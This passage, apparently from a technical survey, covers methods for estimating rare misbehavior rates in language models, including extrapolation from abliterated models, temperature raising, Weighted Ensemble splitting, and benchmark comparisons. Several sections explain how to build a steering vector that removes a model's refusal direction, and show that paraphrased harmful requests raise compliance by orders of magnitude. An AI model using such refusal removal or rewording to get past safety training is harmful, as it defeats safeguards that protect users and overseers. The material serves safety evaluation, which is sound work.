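Extrapolation can fail completely when it misses one of the ways a model produces the behavior. A critic of logit path extrapolation illustrated this with two insults. The unsafe model often calls the user a numbskull but hardly ever a buffoon. The original model calls the user a numbskull in 1 of every million responses and a buffoon in 10. Adding more of the unsafe model makes "numbskull" much more common but leaves "buffoon" as rare as before, so the fitted line gives an estimate of about 1 insult per million responses for the original model, when the true rate is 11 per million.

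The evaluator wouldn't notice this from the measured points. Suppose the unsafe model says "numbskull" in half of its responses and "buffoon" in about one in 100,000, the same rate as the original model. Halfway along the path, insults occur about once in 1,000 responses, and 99% of them are "numbskull". The two insults become equally common only at $\alpha = 0.83$, where their combined rate is 1 in 50,000. Because no point on the path makes "buffoon" more common, finding it takes about as many samples as direct sampling would. The points that the evaluator can measure with a feasible number of samples lie almost perfectly on a straight line, so a good fit doesn't show that the extrapolation is accurate.

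The critic proposed limiting how far the unsafe model can raise any token's probability. With a cap of 2, a token with probability 0.001 under the original model can have at most 0.002 in the mixture. One could then train the unsafe model to cause failures within that limit. Favoring a word that the original almost never uses would add few failures, so training would push the unsafe model toward "buffoon". With ordinary logit mixing, which has no such cap, the unsafe model could cause failures by giving "numbskull" an enormous logit.

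The developers welcomed the idea but said it was closer to importance sampling, since it is mainly a way to choose the distribution to sample from. The critic agreed but suggested it might also help extrapolation if the straight-line trend still held. The cap does guarantee a lower bound on the original model's rate of misbehavior. If it limits the sampler to a factor of 2 at each of five tokens and the original model writes the rest, no kind of misbehavior can become more than 32 times as common, so the original model's rate must be at least 1/32 of the rate in the mixture. Because this is only a lower bound, it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

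Missed routes are a practical concern. In one of Xun and colleagues' tasks, the model explains what "get sandbagged" means, and a hit is any response containing a certain swear word. In a typical hit from the model itself, the word appears in the middle of an attempted explanation. With a system prompt chosen to elicit the behavior, one hit was instead abuse aimed at the user. Both count as profanity, but such abuse is weak evidence of how often the model swears while attempting an explanation.

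The researchers measured such mismatches over 21 tasks, using a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalizes a sampler for giving too little probability to the model's real hits. Methods that take little compute, such as prompting, stopped improving while they were still far from the true mix. Blending a sampler's next-token predictions with the original model's brought every method they tried it on closer to that mix, and the samplers furthest away generally improved the most. This supports measuring points near the original model when the budget allows. It would not help with a route like "buffoon", because blending would not make that route any more common.

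### Heating as a path toward random text

Raising the temperature above 1 is a special case of the same path, in which the unsafe model is replaced with one that gives every token the same logit. The term $(1 - \alpha)\,z_{\text{unsafe}}$ then adds the same amount to every token and cancels in the softmax. This leaves $\alpha\, z_{\text{original}}$, the logits of the original model at temperature $1/\alpha$. Temperature 2 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$ and temperature 1.5 to $\alpha \approx 0.67$. The path begins at $\alpha = 0$, where tokens are drawn uniformly at random.

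Raising the temperature mixes the model with a source of random tokens, which makes unlikely senseless words more probable along with unlikely harmful openings. At the far end of that path, coherent harmful answers practically never occur. Logit path extrapolation instead mixes the model with an abliterated model, which tends to comply and can write a coherent harmful answer. There should therefore be a stretch of this path where misbehavior is common and still resembles what the original model would produce.

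That makes the unsafe variant a better starting point for long answers, if one exists in which the behavior is common. Removing refusals may do nothing to make a model invent tool results, for example. The evaluator also needs access to the logits of both models. Heating needs only a temperature control, and it might help with routes to the behavior that a particular unsafe model suppresses, since it raises the odds of every unlikely token relative to the top one. Heating may be enough for misbehavior that takes only a few words.

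### What accelerated life tests assume

Engineers have long had a similar problem with components that almost never fail. In its reliability handbook, NIST, the US standards agency, advises testing the components under greater stress, such as a higher temperature, and using a model to extrapolate the results to normal conditions.

The best-known model is the Arrhenius equation, which gives the time to failure as

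$$t_f = A\, e^{\Delta H / kT}$$

where $T$ is the absolute temperature, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $A$ is a scaling factor and $\Delta H$ is the *activation energy*, which depends on the material and on the way it fails. The logarithm of the failure time is a straight line in $1/T$, just as the log-odds are for a single logit gap. Heating a part from 25°C to 125°C makes it fail 133 times faster if $\Delta H$ is 0.5 electronvolts, and 17,597 times faster if it is 1.0.

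The slope formulas are also alike. Ruoff (2026), in *What Rate Theories Compute*, describes the chemist Richard Tolman's 1920 result that, under certain conditions, the activation energy of a reaction is the mean energy of the molecules that react minus the mean energy of all the reactant molecules. This is nearly the same as the slope formula for tokens, because a logit behaves like an energy with its sign reversed. Activation energies can be negative, in which case the reaction speeds up as the temperature falls. Ruoff warns that a straight plot doesn't identify the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same line, and that a change in pathway can make the plot curve.

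Accelerated testing therefore depends on higher stress causing the same failures that would occur in normal use, only faster. NIST calls this true acceleration. A guide from the standards body ASTM likewise assumes that the same failure mechanism operates at both stress levels, and it calls the validity of this assumption crucial to the final estimate.

A second mechanism can make the extrapolation wrong, as the two activation energies above illustrate. Suppose that at 125°C, 99% of failures come from a mechanism with $\Delta H = 1.0$ and 1% from one with $\Delta H = 0.5$. At 25°C, the first is 17,597 times slower but the second is only 133 times slower, so the second now causes 57% of failures. An engineer who applied the factor of 17,597 to all failures would predict less than half the true failure rate. The two-route example for tokens has the same structure.

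Measurements taken at too high a temperature can also distort extrapolation in a real stability study. *Bayesian modeling of predictive stability under generalized Arrhenius non-linear kinetics* (2026) reanalyzes measurements of a product stored at 5, 25, 37 and 45°C. Above about 40°C, reactions may run faster than the Arrhenius equation predicts, which would make the fitted line too steep and the product look too stable in cold storage. One set of predictions changed substantially when the analysis left out the 45°C data, which suggests that its apparent accuracy had depended on measurements that violated the model's assumptions. An evaluator can run the same check by refitting without the highest sampling temperature and seeing how much the estimate changes.

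NIST also advises engineers to separate failures by type, because each type generally has its own acceleration factor. In the two-route example, fitting separate lines for the token at −9 and for the thousand others would give the exact odds at every temperature. But the token at −9 accounts for only 8% of the hits at temperature 2, so the evaluator would need about 1,200 hits to get 100 of that type. The judge would also have to recognize the types, and kinds of harmful answer are harder to tell apart than cracked and corroded parts. Sorting also helps only with routes that appear among the hits, so an evaluator who never sees the word "buffoon" cannot fit a second line for it.

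## Sampling from a steered model

An evaluator who has a model's weights can make an unsafe version of it without any training by *steering* it, which means changing its internal activations as it generates text. The evaluator uses the steered model as the proposal and reweights its hits in the same way as hits from a heated model. The quality of the estimate depends on how closely the steered model's misbehavior resembles the original's.

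### Building a steering vector

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's *activation*. A *steering vector* is a direction in the space of activations that is associated with a particular behavior. To find one, researchers run the model on two sets of examples, one with the behavior and one without, then average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other. Features specific to individual examples mostly cancel, leaving what separates the two sets.

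For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues follow earlier work which found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and compare the activations just before the response begins. The comparison at each layer and token position gives a candidate direction, and they choose one using 32 more requests of each kind. Removing the right direction should make the model comply with harmful requests while barely changing its output on harmless ones, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

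If $r$ is the chosen direction, scaled to length one, the steered model replaces every activation $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \lambda\,(r \cdot h)\,r.$$

The steering strength $\lambda$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes the direction completely. For example, if an activation were just (2.5, 0.7) and the first number represented refusal, a strength of 0.8 would change it to (0.5, 0.7). Angell and colleagues often use a strength below 1 because a partly steered model stays closer to the original.

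Steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy require a slightly different method. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with a system prompt that encourages the trait and once with an ordinary one. A judge discards incoherent answers, as well as answers that lack the trait under the first prompt or show it under the second. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations over the response, and steering adds a multiple of it to the model's activations at one layer.

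### Why a steered model can beat a heated one

Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more probable at every step, while a good steering vector mostly affects the choices that matter for the behavior. The two methods therefore produce different importance weights.

In the earlier example, the compliant opening has a logit 12 below the refusing token's, and 200 choices follow between a word with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. If steering narrows the gap at the opening to 2 and shifts the later probabilities only slightly, to 0.88 and 0.12, the model complies in 12% of responses. The mean squared weight per later token is 0.9²/0.88 + 0.1²/0.12, or 1.0038, which compounds over 200 tokens to about 2.1, compared with 7 billion at temperature 2. For a relative error of 10%, an evaluator would need about 1,700 steered samples instead of 16 million direct ones.

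This gain is easily lost, though. If steering shifts the probabilities of the later choices to 0.8 and 0.2, the mean squared weight over 200 tokens is about 180,000. The same precision then takes around 155 million samples, ten times as many as direct sampling needs, even though the steered model complies as often as before.

### Choosing the settings with the cross-entropy method

Angell and colleagues keep the proposal close to the target in two ways, both of which also work for heated models. They mix the steered model's next-token probabilities with the target's, or let the target finish the response after the first few tokens. The settings to choose are the mixing weight, the number of tokens sampled before the target takes over, the steering strength and, for traits, the layer.

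The ideal proposal would be the target restricted to its own hits. It would produce nothing but hits, each with a weight equal to the misbehavior rate, so a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can sample from it without already having solved the problem, but one can look for the settings that come closest. The *cross-entropy method*, a standard tool in rare-event estimation, does this by minimizing

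$$\hat{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i)\,\log q_\phi(x_i).$$

$\phi$ is one combination of settings, and $q_\phi$ is the proposal it produces. The $k$ responses $x_i$ come from a pilot run that uses randomly chosen settings for each response. The judge's verdict $h(x_i)$ excludes responses that aren't hits. The weight $w(x_i)$ is the response's probability under the target divided by its probability in the pilot, so hits that the target would plausibly produce count for more. The last factor is the hit's log-probability under the candidate settings. Because of the minus sign, the settings that give the target's typical hits the highest probability get the lowest score. The evaluator can score a new combination by running the model over the pilot responses again, without generating new ones.

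The method doesn't always choose the settings that produce the most hits. Suppose two harmful responses appear equally often in the pilot, one with a weight of 0.01 and the other with a weight of 0.001. Strong steering gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1, for a hit rate of about 10%. Weak steering gives each a probability of 0.01, for a hit rate of 2%. Leaving out the constant factor, strong steering scores 0.071 and weak steering scores 0.051, so the method chooses weak steering for its lower score. This is the right choice because the weakly steered model needs about a tenth as many samples for the same precision.

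However, the objective is itself a weighted estimate, so it can't reward a proposal for covering a route that the pilot never found. It may also give some requests too much influence. Angell and colleagues tune on a tenth of their requests and then use one proposal for all of them. A request's weighted hits average out to its misbehavior rate, so if the objective adds up over requests, one with a rate of 1 in 100 has 1,000 times the influence of one with a rate of 1 in 100,000. The chosen settings would then suit the requests that least need the method. Dividing each request's contribution by the sum of its weights would fix this.

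### A thousand steered samples against 10,000 direct ones

The main test used the five models and 313 StrongREJECT requests from the repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 responses from the chosen proposal and compared the weighted estimate with the count from 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates agreed well with the direct counts. The paper reports that weighted estimates match the direct ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples have only a 5% chance of including even one hit.

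Steering reduces compute by less than it reduces the number of samples, because each steered response must also be run through the original model and tuning takes compute too. The comparison may also have used fairly short responses. Example commands in rangell's *LMTailRisk*, the code released with the paper, limit answers to harmful requests to 150 tokens and responses in the trait tests to 1,000.

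The trait tests covered sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 leading questions for each trait. One question asked the model to agree that nine-to-five work schedules are outdated, and another asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. A response counted as a hit if another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. Weighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and the advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

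### The estimates nobody checked

The comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no hits, according to a footnote in the paper. This excludes most requests for one of the safest models. Based on the share of requests with at least one hit, the comparison covers about 311 requests for Llama-3.2-1B, 85 for Phi-4 and 56 for Olmo-3-7B.

Excluding requests with no hits means that the method's accuracy is known only for rates down to about 1 in 10,000, although the method is needed mainly for lower rates. The exclusion is understandable, since a count of zero can't be compared with an estimate on a logarithmic scale. Direct counts are also unreliable near that limit. If a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 produces a hit in 10,000 tries, the direct count gives a rate at least ten times too high, and an accurate weighted estimate will look at least ten times too low.

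Liu and colleagues later used the method as a baseline for their own. They used 1,024 samples from Llama-3.1-8B for requests in three StrongREJECT categories, averaged the results over five runs and compared them with 10,000 direct samples.

| Category | Direct rate | Hit rate when steered | Weighted estimate | Effective sample size of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 5.9 |
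| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 4.7 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% | 1.0 |

These errors, of 31% to 129%, look bad for the method, but the third column suggests that something was wrong with the proposal. In two categories the steered model misbehaved less often than the original, so there was no reason to use it. Direct sampling with the same budget would have given about 27 and 39 hits in those categories and typical errors below 20%. Authors rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, and these results show little beyond the fact that the method can fail when someone else sets it up. (An evaluator could have spotted the failure with a few hundred direct samples.)

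The same paper includes a test at a rate where steering should help. A 33-million-parameter story-writing model produces a toxic continuation of one prompt about 1.2 times in 100,000. The steered proposal produced toxic continuations 45% of the time, and its estimates averaged 1.7 in 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples. That average is within the noise of the reference rate, which comes from about 13 toxic continuations in a million direct samples. But the spread between runs was more than twice the average, so a single run could easily have been far off.

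On another prompt, Liu and colleagues also changed the definition of a hit after sampling. The steered estimate was within 3% of the reference at the original toxicity threshold. When they lowered the threshold and reused the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low because the proposal rarely produced the milder toxicity that now counted. An evaluator who revises the judge's instructions should therefore tune the proposal again.

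### Twenty-five ways to make the same request

Because the estimates took little compute, it was practical to test how much the wording of a request matters. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to get around refusals. Grok-3 declined to paraphrase four requests related to biological weapons, which left 309 requests.

Rewording a request often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. One request was for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Phi-4, the estimate rose by a factor of 300 million, from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the worst paraphrase, a request for ways to "belittle" someone. The worst paraphrase raised the estimate from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³ for Llama-3.1-8B, and from zero to 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B.

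The upper ends of these ranges have some independent support. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked by drawing 100 direct samples for each of 100 requests, in the original wording and in the worst paraphrase. Switching from the original wording to the worst paraphrase raised the share of requests with at least one harmful response from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

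The lower ends have no such support. Checking a rate of 5 in a trillion directly would take about 600 billion responses. If the original wording produced no hits in 10,000 direct samples, those samples show only that its rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. The true ratio between the two wordings' rates could be 300 million or five. Qwen's estimate of zero can't be correct for a model sampled without truncation, and presumably means that no steered response to that wording was a hit.

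Angell and colleagues also used estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the worst rates among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. The split was random, so if it separated individual paraphrases, nearly every request in the second group had a closely related request in the first.

### Do the proposal's hits resemble the target's?

A direct count can show that a weighted estimate is wrong, but not why. PosteriorBench, a benchmark that Xun and colleagues built at the research organization Transluce, also compares the proposal's hits with genuine ones. It has 21 tasks, three for each of seven behaviors, and takes the genuine hits from the 50 million responses per prompt described earlier. To pass, a proposal must produce hits at least 10% of the time and use no more than twice the compute of ordinary sampling.

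The benchmark scores each proposal with two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a response $x$ makes up a share $P_{\text{hit}}(x)$ of the target's hits and $Q_{\text{hit}}(x)$ of the proposal's, they are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_x P_{\text{hit}}(x)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{hit}}(x)}{Q_{\text{hit}}(x)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_x Q_{\text{hit}}(x)\,\ln\frac{Q_{\text{hit}}(x)}{P_{\text{hit}}(x)}.$$

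The forward version averages over the target's hits and is large if the proposal rarely produces some of them. The reverse version averages over the proposal's hits and is large if many of them are unlike anything the target produces. Both are zero if the distributions match. The next table shows two invented proposals for a model whose swearing takes three forms.

| Kind of hit | Target | Proposal A | Proposal B |
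|---|---|---|---|
| Swears while explaining something | 50% | 99.9% | 25% |
| Quotes a song that contains swearing | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Abuses the user | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Forward divergence | | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Reverse divergence | | 0.7 | 6.2 |

Proposal A gives worse estimates. A sample of 100 of its hits has a 90% chance of including no songs, in which case the estimate will be half the true rate. If the explanations all have similar weights, the effective sample size will be close to 100 even when the estimate is wrong in this way. Half of Proposal B's hits are abuse that the target almost never produces, but these get tiny weights, and the other half give an accurate estimate. The forward divergence is therefore the better guide to the accuracy of a weighted estimate, while the reverse divergence matters more for finding realistic examples to read.

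### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning compared

Xun and colleagues tested several ways of building a proposal. The simplest was a fixed system prompt that asks for the behavior. They also had a language model write many system prompts, sometimes 1,024 or more, and picked the best. For steering, they used the kind of vectors that Angell and colleagues use for traits. For fine-tuning, they sampled the original model until they had enough genuine examples of the behavior, then trained a copy of the model on them. The table gives the forward and reverse divergences on five of the tasks, with fine-tuning at its largest budget and the selected prompt as the best of 1,024.

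| Behavior | Rate | Fine-tuning | Selected prompt | Fixed prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 2.5 in 100 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 11.2 / 16.0 | 10.6 / 12.0 | 10.3 / 10.7 |
| Mention of goblins | 1.1 in 10,000 | 2.3 / 3.0 | 8.3 / 11.2 | 10.1 / 18.2 | Too few hits |
| Profanity, first prompt | 5.6 in 100,000 | 3.1 / 4.3 | 25.1 / 25.2 | 16.3 / 23.1 | 50.0 / 47.3 |
| Mention of ChatGPT | 5.1 in 100,000 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 18.2 / 8.6 | 22.0 / 25.6 | Too few hits |
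| Profanity, second prompt | 1.8 in 100,000 | 6.7 / 6.6 | 20.8 / 18.7 | 19.8 / 23.8 | 48.6 / 46.5 |

Steering passed the 10% threshold on 12 of the 21 tasks and never passed it on the other nine. Whether it worked depended more on the behavior than on how rare the behavior was. Over a wider set of 108 tasks, steering always reached the threshold for em dashes, profanity, repeated words and Chinese characters, and never for goblins, ChatGPT or phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y". On the profanity tasks, though, the steered model mostly wrote incoherent strings of words that included a swear word, which explains why the divergences there were close to 50, the cap on the forward score.

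The methods also differ greatly in compute, which the benchmark measures in inferences. One inference is roughly the compute needed to generate or score one response. On the first profanity task, finding the selected prompt took about 19,000 inferences, steering took 33,000, and fine-tuning took 3.7 million. A fixed prompt requires none to build. The less compute-intensive methods hardly improved beyond about 100,000 inferences. Fine-tuning caught up with them after about a million and kept improving.

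### What this means for weighted estimates

By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, a weighted estimate needs roughly $e^{D}/h$ samples, where $D$ is the forward divergence and $h$ is the proposal's hit rate. On the em dash task, steering had a divergence of 10.3 and a hit rate of 19%, so it would need about 156,000 samples. Direct sampling would produce 100 hits in 4,000 samples.

Xun and colleagues also measured the errors directly, using 960 samples from each proposal. Estimates from the best prompt-based methods were off by a factor of 20 to 90 on average, and those from fine-tuning at its largest budget by a factor of about four. Proposals that needed fewer than 960 samples according to the rule gave a median estimate only 7% too low. The rest mostly gave estimates that were too low, and the shortfall grew with the number of samples they needed. An estimate of 5 in a trillion could therefore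 mean that the model almost never misbehaves on that request, or that the proposal missed the ways the model misbehaves.

Fine-tuning makes little sense as a way to estimate a rate, even though it looks like the best option in these comparisons. With about a million inferences, the median training set contained 304 genuine hits, all found by direct sampling. Counting those hits gives the rate to within about 6%, far better than the weighted estimate from the model trained on them. The fine-tuned model is more useful for generating further realistic examples with little compute.

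An evaluator studying a rare behavior can't compute either divergence, since both require the true rate and the forward one also requires hits sampled from the target. The evaluator can still rank proposals by their reverse divergence. The logarithm of a proposal's hit rate plus the average log-weight of its hits estimates the logarithm of the true rate minus the reverse divergence. The true rate is the same for every proposal, so the highest score indicates the lowest reverse divergence. A refined version of this score chose better prompts than the cross-entropy objective did. But a proposal like A in the example, which misses half of the target's hits, still scores well because its reverse divergence is low.

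These results are much less encouraging than those of Angell and colleagues, and the two are hard to reconcile. The difference may be partly because PosteriorBench requires a hit rate of 10%. For a behavior with a rate of 1 in 100,000, a proposal with a hit rate of 1% would help a lot, and reaching 10% may require steering hard enough to ruin the text. Angell and colleagues also tuned the steering strength together with mixing and switching, whereas PosteriorBench added these afterward. Their main test concerned compliance with harmful requests, which may depend on a single direction in a way that mentioning goblins does not. PosteriorBench doesn't test such requests, so it can't show whether steering works better for them.

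The main benchmark is also limited to a model with 0.8 billion parameters, responses of at most 50 tokens and behaviors that a text pattern can detect. Xun and colleagues tested two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and the low-compute methods again had high divergences. On the small model, they tested two behaviors that only a language model can judge, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a human body, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse than on the main benchmark, partly because divergence accumulates with each token. None of the tests covers rates below 1 in 100,000 or models that take actions over many steps.

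### Training a proposal without examples

Steering and fine-tuning both need examples of the behavior. Examples are easy to get for harmful requests or sycophancy, but they may not exist for a failure that nobody has seen. Yang and colleagues avoid needing examples by training the proposal's weights toward a *surrogate*, a score that can be computed from the model's token probabilities even when no response is a hit.

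For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the surrogate could be the probability of issuing a delete command. Many responses with such a command will be harmless, and the judge will reject them, which wastes some samples. Leaving some forms of the failure out of the surrogate is a more serious error, because training will then steer the proposal away from them. A second term in the training objective penalizes the proposal for moving too far from the original model, and the effective sample size determines the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can't guarantee coverage of routes to the failure that never appear in the samples.

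Tests of the method covered more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the compute used for training, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ that depend on whether certain tokens appear. With 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. These estimates are imprecise, but they are among the few at such low rates that anyone has checked. The events are much simpler than deleting a database, and a good surrogate for a complicated failure may be hard to design.

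### Random noise in the activations

Another way to avoid needing examples would be to add random noise to the activations and see how the model responds. No published work seems to use this as a proposal distribution and reweight the responses. The closest is *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which makes random moves in activation space, guided toward activations that produce a chosen token. But the probability it estimates depends on an assumed distribution of the final activation before the model picks a token, so it doesn't give the rate of a behavior in complete responses.

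Reweighting would be possible in principle. If the software records the noise $z$ it added for each response, the noisy model is another steered model with known token probabilities $Q_z(x)$. Provided that this model can produce every hit, the average of $P(x)\,h(x)/Q_z(x)$ over its responses is the true rate for any value of $z$, and so also when $z$ varies at random. The evaluator does not need to compute the probability of a response averaged over all possible noise.

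Random noise is a very inefficient way to cause a particular behavior. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically only 1/64 of the vector's length. To push the model away from refusal as hard as a steering vector does, the noise would have to be about 64 times as long, and half the time it would push toward refusal instead. Noise that strong would probably make the text incoherent. Small random variations around a good steering vector seem more promising, since they might elicit the behavior in a few ways that the vector alone misses, but nobody appears to have tested this.

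## Continuing promising partial responses

Direct sampling finishes every response, whether it opens with a firm refusal or has begun to comply. An evaluator can often tell partway through which responses are more likely to end in misbehavior. It then makes sense to abandon some of the unpromising ones, sample several continuations of the promising ones, and correct the misbehavior count accordingly. In the simplest version, every token comes from the target model at its deployed settings, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate proposal distribution that resembles the target model's.

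### A small probability as a product

Suppose that a response can end in misbehavior only by passing through stages $A_1$ to $A_K$ in order. The misbehavior rate is then

$$p = \Pr(A_1)\,\Pr(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots\Pr(A_K \mid A_{K-1}).$$

The model might have to avoid an immediate refusal, start on an answer, reach the dangerous part and give details that work. If one in 10 of the responses that reach each stage passes it, 1 in 10,000 responses passes all four.

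An evaluator can measure each factor separately. Of 1,000 partial responses, about 100 pass the first stage. The evaluator copies each of these about ten times to restore the total to 1,000, then has the model continue them to the second stage. After four stages, the product of the four measured fractions has a relative error of about 19%. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 complete responses to match that, whereas the staged method needs 4,000 short continuations. This assumes that the responses that pass a stage are about equally likely to pass the next. If only two of the first 100 had any real chance of going further, the error would be far larger.

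*Adaptive multilevel splitting* chooses its stages as it runs, scoring the whole population and setting each threshold from those scores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies it to activations. Copies of an activation are identical, so the algorithm then has to move them apart at random, whereas copies of a partial response diverge on their own once the model continues them. A closely related method, which engineers call subset simulation, can also search over prompts.

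### One round of Weighted Ensemble

The Weighted Ensemble method that Liu and colleagues propose needs no fixed stages or thresholds. It adapts a technique from 1996 for simulating how proteins bind to each other. The algorithm keeps a fixed number $N$ of partial responses, each with a share of the total probability. All of them start empty, with a share of $1/N$. At regular checkpoints, the algorithm does the following:

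1. It extends every partial response with tokens sampled from the target model, leaving the shares unchanged.
2. It sorts the partial responses into groups using some signal of where they are heading, such as the model's internal activations.
3. It gives each group about the same number of places and fills them by drawing from the group's members, with replacement, in proportion to their shares. In a sparse group most members get copied, and in a crowded group many disappear.
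4. It divides each group's total share equally among its new members.

Suppose there are 300 partial responses, and the signal separates them into three groups at the first checkpoint.

| Group | Number before | Total share | Number after | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm refusals | 270 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.009 |
| Hedged openings | 27 | 0.09 | 100 | 0.0009 |
| Compliant openings | 3 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 |

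The model now finishes all 300 responses. If 10 of the last group end in misbehavior and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.0001, or 1 in 1,000. Sampling 300 responses directly would most likely have produced no misbehavior.

The ten hits are less informative than ten independent ones because they all come from only three openings, and another run might have produced one compliant opening or six. Allowing for this, the relative error is about 65%. Direct sampling would need roughly 2,400 responses to match that. Hits that share an opening make a single run look more precise than it is, so it is safer to estimate the error from the spread between several independent runs.

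### Why any grouping is right on average

Let $\psi(x_{1:t})$ be the probability that the target model, continuing normally from the partial response $x_{1:t}$, ends in misbehavior. If the $i$-th partial response has share $s_i$ and misbehavior probability $\psi_i$, the sum $\sum_i s_i\,\psi_i$ equals the misbehavior rate $p$ at the start, when every response is empty. At the end, $\psi$ is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the estimate.

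Extending the responses doesn't change the expected sum, because $\psi$ before an extension is the average of its possible values afterward. Copying and dropping don't change it either. If a group with total share $S$ gets $n$ places, each place goes to member $i$ with probability $s_i/S$ and carries a share of $S/n$. The group's expected contribution is

$$n \cdot \frac{S}{n}\sum_i \frac{s_i}{S}\,\psi_i = \sum_i s_i\,\psi_i,$$

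which is what it was before. The grouping rule and the number of places have both dropped out. The algorithm can therefore group responses by any information available at the checkpoint, and can switch rules between checkpoints, as long as every occupied group keeps at least one place.

Copying and dropping responses within a group adds a variance of $S^2 V/n$, where $V$ is the variance of $\psi$ among the group's members. If they all have the same chance of misbehaving, the step adds no error. To keep this variance small, the signal only has to group responses with similar chances of misbehaving, even if it predicts those chances poorly.

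If the signal in the example doesn't distinguish compliant openings from firm refusals, the two groups contain 273 and 27 partial responses, with 150 places each. All three compliant openings then have a 19% chance of disappearing at this step. Otherwise, each surviving copy counts for 1.8 times as much as before. The estimate is still right on average, but it is less precise than if the evaluator had finished the original 300 responses.

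### What the signal was worth in practice

The judge's score does little to show which partial responses are worth continuing early on, because it mostly measures how bad the text already is, and after a few words nearly all responses look equally harmless. Liu and colleagues therefore start by clustering the model's activations, which may show where a response is heading before the text does, and switch to the judge's score later.

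The Weighted Ensemble test used the same small story model and prompt as the steering test, and again had 40 runs. The reference rate for this model and prompt is about 1.2 toxic continuations in 100,000. The gain is the number of direct samples needed to match the precision of one Weighted Ensemble sample.

| Signal for grouping | Mean estimate per 100,000 | Spread between runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
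| Random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Judge's score throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token, then score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Layer 4, average over tokens, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

A good signal clearly helps, but the best gain is only about a factor of two. These configurations were also selected, and 40 runs measure the spread only roughly when a few runs dominate it. The paper gives no gain figures for its two rival methods. Applying the same formula to their spreads gives about 0.6 for steering and 0.5 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, so neither would have beaten direct sampling on this prompt.

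A single run can give a poor estimate even when the average across runs is close to the reference rate. With the best signal, the spread between runs was still larger than the rate itself. With random groups, about nine runs in ten apparently found no hits, and the few that did gave estimates high enough to bring the average up.

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, in five runs of 1,024 samples each, Weighted Ensemble's mean estimates were 14% too low for disinformation, 16% too low for hate and harassment, and 26% too high for illegal goods. Steering had errors of 31% to 129% on the same requests. Direct sampling is again the more informative comparison. In the first two categories, Weighted Ensemble's hits had an effective sample size of about 6, while direct sampling with the same budget would have produced about 27 and 39 hits. Weighted Ensemble looks more useful for illegal goods, the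 rarest of the three at 0.25%, where its estimates varied less than half as much between runs as direct sampling's would.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage over steered sampling when the definition of misbehavior changes after sampling, because it always samples from the target distribution. In the test that lowered the toxicity threshold, the steered estimate was 58% too low, while the versions of Weighted Ensemble that grouped partial responses by activations were within about 2% of the new rate.

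Weighted Ensemble also doesn't use token probabilities, so someone without access to the model's internals could group partial responses by the judge's score. They would need an interface that lets them submit the beginning of a response for the model to continue. The deployed truncation rule applies automatically, and long responses don't produce the enormous weights that ruin heated sampling. On Llama-3.1-8B, grouping by score alone gave errors of 32% to 61%.

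### Learning which responses are promising

Weighted Ensemble needs only a rough indication of $\psi$, whereas *twisted sequential Monte Carlo* trains a function, called a *twist*, to approximate $\psi$. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) used twists to direct computation toward promising partial responses. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026), which concerns models that don't write strictly from left to right, defines the ideal twist as the expected final value if the model continues as usual. This expectation equals $\psi$ when the final value is the judge's verdict.

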